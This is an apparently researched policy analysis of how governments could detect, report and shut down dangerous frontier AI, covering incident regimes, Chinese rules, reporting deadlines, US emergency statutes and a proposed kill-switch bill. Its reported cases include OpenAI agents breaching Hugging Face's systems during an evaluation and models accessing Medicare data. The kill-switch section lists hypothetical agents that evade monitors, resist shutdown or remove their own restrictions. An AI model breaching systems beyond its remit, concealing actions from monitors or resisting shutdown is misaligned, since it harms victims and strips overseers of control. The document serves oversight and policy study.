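If the government accepted that responsibility, the hidden audio recorder that prosecutors describe at OpenAI would be a counterintelligence matter even before any weights were stolen. The government would also have to provide things the companies lack, such as thorough staff vetting and information about foreign spies. But the arrangement would give security agencies more influence over a technology that many people use. In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks such a shift is coming anyway and that the security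 risks are real. He warns that it could leave frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or unpredictable political appointees, and he wants security measures that also distribute some of the power.

### An incident regime, step by step

None of these preparations covers what a company's engineers should do when something goes wrong. Ortega (2025), writing at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes a legal procedure for that in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. The proposal borrows from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, because the worst accidents in those fields could also kill thousands of people.

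| Step | What the law would require | Ortega's hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a model | A company argues that its model's safeguards resist jailbreaks, so the model is not a cyber threat |
| Recognition | The developer checks whether an event weakens any claim in the case | It finds that someone used the model to prepare deceptive messages to employees of the electricity grid |
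| Notice | The developer tells a government agency within 24 hours of discovery | It calls an emergency line after six hours |
| Containment | The agency coordinates a response if one is needed | The agency warns the grid's operators and gives the attacker's details to law enforcement |
| Investigation | The developer gives the agency access to the model and its records | Beginning 20 days after the notice, the agency traces the failure to a new jailbreak |
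| Stronger security | Developers must make the changes the agency requires | They test future models against similar jailbreaks |

A national security case is a safety case limited to the most extreme threats. The developer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. For example, it might claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit software flaws. To support this, it could give the model to a group of such people and show that they do no better than they would without it.

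Ortega then defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the case. He prefers this to the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" harms such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An on-call engineer may be unable to tell whether an attack on a water plant meets that test, especially if no water expert is available. It is easier to check whether the attack contradicts a claim in the case.

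The definition also covers near misses, as nuclear rules do. In 2024, an American nuclear plant had to report that a secondary containment system had been out of operation for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. If developers reported comparable failures, an agency could learn from them before anyone was hurt.

A developer could avoid reports by claiming very little in its case. Ortega would let the agency review each case before release and require some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But almost any jailbreak weakens a broad claim slightly, and he leaves open how much evidence should count. Amazon's June report about Fable 5 would probably have qualified if Anthropic had claimed that its safeguards blocked such requests, even though several weaker models could do the same things. An agency could receive hundreds of notices like that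 one and overlook a serious one.

The 24-hour deadline is a compromise, because a company may know very little by then. The notice would only have to describe what happened, its effects and the company's response so far. Other fields have similar deadlines. Laboratories have 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health that a modified organism has escaped, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an event, depending on how serious it is. Airlines must notify accident investigators immediately.

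During containment, the agency would mostly coordinate the work of others. After an AI-assisted attack on the grid, for instance, it would help power companies and other agencies restore service. Ortega points out that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed American airspace within an hour of the first attack on the World Trade Center in 2001. The FAA already directed the country's air traffic. An AI agency could warn victims on its first day, but it would need a further power, such as the shutdown orders proposed in Congress, to stop a developer's computers.

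After the danger has passed, the agency could investigate the cause and require changes at other developers too, as regulators in other fields have done after disasters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and aviation regulators required stronger cockpit doors after the September 11 attacks. For AI, an agency would need staff who could analyze a jailbreak or search a model's logs, and Ortega does not examine whether the government could hire them.

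The regime would not have covered the July breach. It applies only to publicly released models, although Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal ones. He also does not consider how developers should discover incidents or how hard they should look.

### China's four phases

China is adapting an emergency system that it already uses for natural disasters, severe accidents and epidemics. In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the system's four phases to generative AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

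| Phase | What an AI provider or the authorities could do |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set capability thresholds with matching safeguards; open a direct channel between developers and officials |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly; watch for suspicious requests and for AI systems copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Restrict or suspend the model; fix the flaw; report to the authorities |
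| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame; update safeguards; rehearse past incidents |

The table combines current practice with the paper's own suggestions. The official guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, so a provider can respond differently to a small fault and a major attack. They also recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. This makes detection a separate phase, whereas Ortega's procedure begins once a developer has discovered something.

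The guidelines do not bind companies, but some other Chinese rules do. Since August 2023, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilize people has had to register it and pass a security assessment before release. Comparable steps are voluntary under the American framework. The Chinese assessments largely concern political content, discrimination and ordinary security, so *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks. Only three of the 13 Chinese developers surveyed by the social enterprise Concordia AI had released any risk evaluation results.

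Chinese authorities showed in early 2026 that they can move quickly. After an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw had spread through technology companies and local governments, central regulators restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand a user and delete emails or important business data. An industry alliance advised organizations to monitor the agent and immediately shut down risky behavior they found.

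This was a real but fairly simple emergency response. The government told organizations it controls to limit their use of a program, and nobody had to find or stop an escaped AI system. So the episode is better evidence of how fast officials can issue instructions than of how well they could contain a loss of control.

### Reporting deadlines in California, New York and Europe

China's system leaves much of the work to the provider. The American state laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are more specific about when a developer has to tell the authorities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* compares them.

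| Rule | Deadline | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB-53 | 24 hours | Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Safety incidents | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Voluntary |
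| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breaches | Voluntary |

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow the voluntary EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that do not sign it must show compliance in some other way. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which could encourage a company to report early, before it knows what the investigation will find.

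The July breach exposed private data and credentials but put nobody in immediate physical danger, so California's 24-hour reporting deadline would probably not have applied. Under the European code, the developer of a released model would have had five days to report a comparable breach.

The penalties are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million, which is less than OpenAI spent on its October search for Linux flaws, and New York will be able to fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. A company might conceal an incident and accept the fine to avoid bad publicity, although it would also risk lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

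### How much delay a deadline can remove

A deadline limits the time between discovering an incident and reporting it, but not the time before discovery, which can be long, as it was in the July breach. The dates below treat all the deadlines as if they had applied and assume that each one started running when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
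| 13 | The attack ends |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
| 21 | A 24-hour deadline would expire |
| 22 | A two-day deadline would expire |
| 23 | A 72-hour deadline would expire |
| 25 | A five-day deadline would expire |

Even the strictest deadline, 24 hours after discovery, would have allowed OpenAI to report ten days after the attack began and eight days after it ended, because the attack went undiscovered for nine days. A 72-hour deadline would have allowed two more days. An earlier report could have helped other possible victims check their systems, but it could not have helped anyone stop the attack, which had ended a week before it was discovered.

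The delay was much longer in the Australian case. OpenAI's models reportedly gained access to Medicare data on June 18, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on September 10. How much a deadline would have helped depends on when OpenAI discovered the access. If it knew on the first day, a 24-hour rule would have shortened the delay by 83 days and a five-day rule by 79. If it found out only on September 9, it could have met the 24-hour deadline without the government hearing any sooner.

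California's law requires developers to report to the state government, so the company in this case could comply without telling the foreign government whose records were exposed. American officials would have to pass the warning on. Wasil and colleagues had asked in 2024 for channels that could carry urgent AI warnings between countries.

Lawmakers could start the reporting period earlier, when a competent company should have noticed the incident. In July, a regulator might have argued that the signs OpenAI's team saw in May gave the company reason to look harder. But this would only let the government punish a slow company afterward. The threat of punishment might persuade developers to monitor their agents more closely, though fines of $1 million are probably too small to do so.

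A more direct approach would be for examiners to stage an escape by an AI agent and measure how long the developer takes to notice. RAND has proposed a similar test of weight isolation using self-copying software. A regulator could then set a maximum time for detection as well as for reporting. Realistic tests would be difficult to design, and a company that detected a staged escape might still miss one that worked differently.

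Victims are another source of warnings. Ortega suggests that customers and companies that build on a model may also need a way to report incidents. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion by July 16 at the latest. If it had given the technical details to an AI emergency office, the office could have asked each leading developer to check them against its own records, and OpenAI might have recognized its agents up to four days sooner. That would still have been three days after the attack ended. To interrupt the attack, someone would have had to notice it within about two days, and OpenAI was best placed to notice because the agents were running in its own tests.

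## What could the US government order today under existing law?

The United States has no statute designed to stop a dangerous AI model. Officials would have to rely on older laws about defense production, foreign commerce, exports and radio. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to make two of Anthropic's models unavailable worldwide for 18 days. The order took effect within hours, but it formally covered only foreigners, and no court decided whether it was lawful. No existing law clearly lets an official stop a training run or switch off a model that only Americans use.

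*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys the options. The institute deliberately included weak candidates, so a law's inclusion does not mean that a court would accept the suggested use. Four of the laws could in theory support a fast order.

| Law | What must come first | What the government could order | Could it reach a model inside a US company? |
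|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | A national defense purpose | Information from companies; priority for certain contracts; allocation of materials and services | Probably for information; for stopping a model, only by an untested route |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency with a largely foreign source | Limits on dealings with foreign countries and nationals | Only through its foreign customers, investors or partners |
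| Export controls | A risk that a transfer would serve a prohibited use | A license requirement, effective at once | Probably for foreign employees who handle weights; doubtful for customers |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | A proclaimed war or national emergency | Closure or takeover of certain devices that emit radio waves | Perhaps, by closing the computers it runs on |

### The Defense Production Act

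Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get industry to make what the military needed. It has since widened the act's definition of national defense several times, and presidents now use the act in other emergencies too.

Title I lets the president make companies prioritize certain contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used the power over contracts to speed up production of masks and ventilators. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The Institute for Law & AI describes how a president might use Title I to slow AI development, by giving scarce chips only to developers that met the government's conditions, or by ordering a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. The institute considers this unlikely because it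 would be far more aggressive than any past use.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information by regulation or subpoena. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI apparently relied on it to make developers report on their training runs, how they protected model weights, and their safety test results. President Trump rescinded that order in 2025, but this did not change the statute. An official who suspected a theft could use section 705 to ask who holds the weights and how the company guards them, but not to order the company to act on the answers.

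Section 708 may be more useful. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defense purposes, and it gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust suits. The institute suggests this could cover an agreement to pause larger training runs or set a common pace for them. That would remove much of the legal risk that keeps AI developers from slowing down together, but the companies would still have to choose to join.

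The act needs periodic renewal, and the memorandum gave its next expiry date as September 2025. The administration treated it as available in February 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, threatened to use it against Anthropic. He wanted to compel the company to supply Claude without its contractual limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such an order would have removed restrictions on a model, which is closer to the act's original purpose than shutting one down.

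### Emergency economic powers and the Communications Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the usual basis for American economic sanctions, lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad.

Presidents have declared emergencies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) dozens of times, but the law also requires a foreign connection, which is harder to establish. If another country stole a model's weights, the president could impose sanctions on the thieves and on companies that did business with them. The president could perhaps also require developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. But if a model escaped its developer's control in California and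 no foreigner was involved, IEEPA would give the president very little power to respond.

The act also exempts personal communications and "informational materials," and nobody has settled whether model weights or a chatbot's answers fall under these exemptions.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is, as written, the closest existing law to a shutdown power. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the president may close or take control of certain radio stations and devices if he considers it necessary for national security or defense. The devices must be able to emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and be suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles.

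Computers emit radiation in that range, so a government lawyer could argue that a data center qualifies if its AI systems can help someone navigate. The Institute for Law & AI found no past use of the power and doubts that a president would try it on AI. Closing a whole data center would also be a crude remedy, because it could shut down other customers' unrelated services.

### How export controls reach inside a company

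The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main system of export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rules cover software and technical information as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

The bureau can impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it a private notice, known as an "is informed" letter, without publishing a draft rule or waiting for comments. The usual grounds are that the item may be used in weapons or by a foreign military. In August 2022, the bureau used such a letter to require a license, effective immediately, for Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

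This is the fastest of the four powers. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters, unlike license applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Fewer reviews save time in an emergency but leave fewer people to catch a mistake.

### Two readings of the president's power

In May 2026, the White House was considering a review system for new frontier models. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) concluded that the president probably could not make developers take part. They rejected IEEPA and the Communications Act because using either would require interpretations that courts would likely reject. They also argued that the Defense Production Act's power to collect information mainly helps officials find weak points in the country's industrial base, and so does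 not fit compelling a company to hand over a model.

The Institute for Law & AI is more generous to the government. It called some of the main objections to Biden's reporting rules legally dubious, including the argument that the act is about production, not restriction. But it said existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing AI.

Both sides doubt that the president could create a complete licensing system alone, and they disagree mainly about what information he can demand. The institute has the better argument about a single demand for records during a real emergency, because section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." Ball and Frazier are more persuasive about routine vetting, which would require every developer to hand over each new model even when officials had no particular threat in mind.

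Ball and Frazier preferred two or three weeks of voluntary testing before release, run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. If the tests showed that a serious cyber incident was likely to occur imminently, the director of CISA could draw on an existing federal fund to help possible victims find and fix weaknesses. This help would not restrain the developer, but it has a much firmer legal basis than an order to withhold the model.

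Their shortlist of national security laws did not include export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic about five weeks later.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sends an "is informed" letter; Anthropic disables both models |
| June 16 | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
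| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| June 26 | A second letter allows approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | A third letter lifts the restrictions on both models |
| July 1 | Access to Fable 5 returns |

The first letter required Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting either model or releasing it to a foreign national anywhere, including the company's foreign employees. Lawful permanent residents did not count as foreign nationals. The requirement would last until the bureau changed or withdrew it, and violating it could lead to criminal and civil penalties, as Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains.

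Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about items that might serve foreign military intelligence.

The letter led to the 18-day suspension, although it did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the complete shutdown as necessary to ensure compliance. A company with good nationality checks could have kept serving customers in the United States, so the same order might have a much smaller effect next time.

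The two sides described the danger very differently. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws it exposed were minor and already known. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both positions and calls the facts murky.

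More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, which supports Anthropic's view that he overreacted, but they may not have seen everything the government saw. Kessler later told Congress that the department had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation performs such assessments. Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence justified the order.

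How the restrictions ended is not much clearer. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5. Those organizations' foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. By then, Anthropic had promised to work with officials on standards for releasing such models.

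Fable 5 remained restricted until Lutnick's June 30 letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### Was using the model an export?

The order's legality depends largely on what a company "exports" when someone abroad types a question into its model. Rozenshtein considers three possible answers: the weights, the dangerous information in a reply, or any use of the model.

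The weights are the easiest case for the government because they are the technology itself. But they normally stay on the developer's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees who work with them, not ordinary customers. Some of those employees might be best able to fix the problem.

The government could also argue that some of a model's answers are exports, such as instructions that help an adversary develop software for cyberattacks. That would support a ban on those answers. To justify blocking all foreigners from using the model at all, officials would have to show that its safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed.

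The broadest theory is that using the model is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch. A customer sees the model's reply but never its weights, architecture or source code. In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. The bureau has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

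Commerce could reasonably reply that distillation may give a foreign company some of the technology without access to the weights. But the bureau's rules do not treat a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer may be able to reconstruct some of its source code. Distillation is more difficult and less exact than that kind of reconstruction, so it is hard to see why it should count as a deemed export.

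The letter's breadth was another problem, because it covered citizens of every foreign country, while the regulation on military intelligence concerns only a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Commerce had sent many private letters about chips, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's scope unprecedented.

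Legion's lawsuit might have settled some of these questions. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the export control statute. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the case after access returned, so the court never ruled. The government can try the same theory again, and the next company to receive such a letter will not know whether it has to obey.

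The Commerce Department could probably stop a developer's foreign employees from handling dangerous weights. Its power to cut off foreign customers is much less certain, and it has no evident power under export law to cut off American ones. Export controls would also have been a poor way to stop the July breach, because a license requirement would mostly have determined which OpenAI employees could work on the model.

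### The executive order of June 2

The voluntary framework for government access to models up to 30 days before release comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order directed agencies to develop classified tests of frontier models' cyber capabilities. The government and each participating developer would choose "trusted partners" who could use a model early to strengthen their defenses.

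The order states that it does not create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. It gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out.

Removing the word "voluntary" from the order would not have made the process mandatory. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. Just Security notes that this order invokes no statute and argues that courts would quickly block a permit system without one. A developer could therefore legally skip the tests and release its model immediately.

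### Has voluntary review become licensing?

Conner doubts that the process is really voluntary, and he makes his fullest case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He notes that the administration promised on June 2 not to require licensing, restricted Anthropic's models on June 12, and two weeks later asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news." The company could release the model broadly only after the administration approved it, and Axios reported that approval on July 8.

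No single step amounts to a license, but Conner argues that a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best models will treat a request as an order. He adds that officials decide, without publishing the rules, which standards apply and who gets early access.

The administration's formal answer is the clause that rules out licensing. Officials can also point out that OpenAI agreed to its delay, and Kessler says the letter to Anthropic came from a separate assessment of risk. In September, the president rejected calls for broad legislation and instead praised AI companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

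But Kessler, who runs export controls, weakened that answer in the same July hearing. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order's process. That warning puts pressure on companies to take part, even though the process is voluntary.

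"Licensing" therefore fairly describes what happened in late June and early July, when Anthropic needed the government's permission and OpenAI behaved as if it did too. The term may no longer fit. No second order of this kind appears to be public, and the government has not published the framework it completed in August. The threat also depends on a disputed reading of export law. A company could challenge that reading in court, but it would lose foreign revenue in the meantime, so most companies would probably cooperate.

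The September accord lists the companies' commitments in some detail, but the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that it leaves open when the government may intervene and with what tools. Cato, which generally favors the accord, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might enforce it through its power to sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC might use that power against a developer that publicly promised safety controls and did not have them.

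The FTC has opened an investigation of several AI companies. In some earlier data cases, its settlements required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data. These cases show that the FTC has power over a model inside a US company, but it usually deals with harm to consumers and has to proceed case by case, which would be far too slow if a model escaped or was stolen.

In October, the president also created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials studying how existing laws apply to AI. Its report is due in early February 2027, 120 days after the October 4 announcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

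### Constitutional limits on licensing and secrecy

A statute that clearly allowed licensing would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that block material before it is published. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though officials claimed publication would harm national security.

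It is unclear how far the First Amendment protects AI models. Courts have held that source code can be protected expression, and in the 1990s some ruled against export rules that kept people from publishing encryption software. The Institute for Law & AI thinks weights may receive less protection than source code because people can't read them as a message and they serve only as instructions to a computer. But a model's answers are words that people read. Limits on publishing weights also raise harder questions than limits on selling access to a private system.

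If a court did treat models as speech, a licensing agency would need clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, and it would have to justify each refusal. The Supreme Court required similar safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state law that made cinemas submit films to a state board. The June letter would have fallen well short of these requirements, because it did not explain the danger in any detail, set no standard that Anthropic could meet and gave no date for a decision.

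Secrecy orders for research would face an even stronger objection, because a scientific paper is plainly speech. The closest precedent is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Its case had relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even when private citizens produce it. Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI, so an agency that tried to classify a private company's research on training methods would have a weaker case.

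The Supreme Court has also limited how far agencies can stretch old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it said that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. A general licensing system for frontier AI would probably need clear authorization under *West Virginia*. A temporary order against one dangerous model might not, especially if it concerned foreign threats, where courts often give the president more freedom.

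No court appears to have ruled on whether the government may license frontier models or classify private AI research. The most relevant decision came in the lawsuit over Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic. After the company refused to drop its two contractual limits, he designated it a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the procurement statute it relied on, unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair process.

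That decision did not concern export controls, and it left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but it suggests how a judge might examine an emergency order. The government's only explanation was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after they had already taken two of the three actions it defended. A few days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The court also found that officials had not shown any urgency that could excuse acting before they heard from Anthropic. An official with real evidence of an approaching attack would have a stronger case, particularly if he wrote down his reasons before acting.

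Judges may also hesitate to interfere while a dispute is under way. In April, an appeals court refused to suspend the supply chain designation. It weighed a financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The district court's judgment came six months after the first actions against Anthropic. At that pace, the government could impose an export order with doubtful legal authority, enforce it for several weeks and withdraw it before a court made a final decision.

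## What would a legal power to shut down an AI system look like?

A law written for this purpose would specify in advance which systems an official can stop, what has to happen first, and how a company can object. The June export order specified none of this. The most detailed American attempt is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on July 23. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow, restrict or switch off a powerful model. As written, it probably would not have applied to either the June jailbreak or the July breach.

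### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill applies only to systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to outsiders through a hosted service or software interface, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

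These thresholds exempt startups, but they could also exclude dangerous models. GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, might have fallen below the computing threshold. Because training keeps getting cheaper, increasingly capable models could fall below a fixed dollar amount.

The revenue test also creates a gap because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. Unless regulators treated all Claude models as one technology, Anthropic could argue that the law would not cover Fable 5 until January 2027. A developer knows least about how a model behaves in public use in the first months after its release.

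The Department of Homeland Security could close some of these gaps when it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, which it would have to do through CISA within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

The bill also covers companies that build on someone else's model. A cloud provider that earned enough from reselling access might need its own way to shut the model down, which would help if the developer could not act.

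### What would allow an order

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds of covered incident, and the examples given here are hypothetical.

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down | An agent deletes the program that would stop it |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | A model that helps run a power grid causes a deadly blackout |
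| Concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | An agent disguises its network traffic |
| Loss of control, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | A model removes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights |

Officials can act on most of these triggers before any harm occurs, which matters because a model can subvert its monitors long before it hurts anyone. But the loss-of-control trigger has no minimum severity, so it might cover an office agent that edited a settings file against instructions. The main protection against overreaction is a requirement that each order be proportionate to the incident.

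In other respects the list is narrow. It covers an AI system gaining access to its own weights but not a spy stealing them. It also omits a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause mass harm, so it would probably not have authorized the June restrictions on Anthropic. In a similar case, officials might turn to export law again.

### How an order would work

| Stage | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
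| Before an incident | The company keeps the technical ability to stop the model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down |
| Within 15 days of learning of an incident | The company reports it |
| Order | The secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then tells the company what to do |
| As soon as practicable | The company preserves the weights and operating records, notifies users where it can and confirms that it has carried out the order |
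| Verification | Officials check through audits, operating data or on-site inspections, and the secretary reports to Congress |
| Within 48 hours of the order | The company may ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| Within five days of that request | The secretary decides; silence counts as a refusal |
| Within 60 days of the order | The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it |

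As Anadolu explains, the government would order the shutdown, but the company would carry it out, and officials would get no direct access to its servers.

When writing its rules, the department would have to consider measures milder than complete shutdown, such as slowing the model's answers, reducing its computing power, disabling one ability, or moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. It would not have to adopt them. The bill never mentions training. An official could argue that stopping a training run is a proportionate response to an incident, but a company could reply that Congress listed only ways to stop a model's use.

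The bill gives developers 15 days to report a loss of control, which is surprisingly long for an emergency law. California already requires developers to report an imminent danger to life within 24 hours. Officials could act sooner if a victim or a journalist told them, and they could issue subpoenas, but they would first have to know what to investigate.

Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would soon ruin it. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year takes in over $20 million a day and could, in theory, pay the fine and keep operating. The department would have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine, but the attorney general could also seek a court order enforcing the law.

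The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions a company could meet to get its model back. The first June letter to Anthropic had the same problem.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. This weakens Reason's complaint that the bill was a hasty reaction to one incident. The breach may have hastened the bill's introduction, but the text already existed.

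That may also explain why the bill applies so poorly to the breach. Two OpenAI models took part. OpenAI never offered customers the research model behind most of the activity, so the bill would not have covered it. OpenAI did sell the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only since that summer, so a strict reading of the revenue test would exclude it too.

The exclusion for testing is a further obstacle, because OpenAI described the breach as occurring "during an internal evaluation," according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its faults, as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI would have had the stronger argument.

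Some exclusion for testing makes sense, because developers deliberately test whether models will resist a shutdown, and a law that treated every case of resistance in a test as an emergency would discourage that testing. Congress could exclude only incidents whose effects stay inside the test environment, and extend the law to models that a company uses internally. The law would then cover a similar breach, but the response would still be too slow. OpenAI recognized the agents as its own on July 20, so it could have waited until August 4 to report an attack that had ended on July 13.

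### Where the bill stands

In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on January 3; otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it.

His position is about to improve, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18 and the party takes control of both houses in January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. But the president, who rejected broad AI legislation in September, could still veto the bill.

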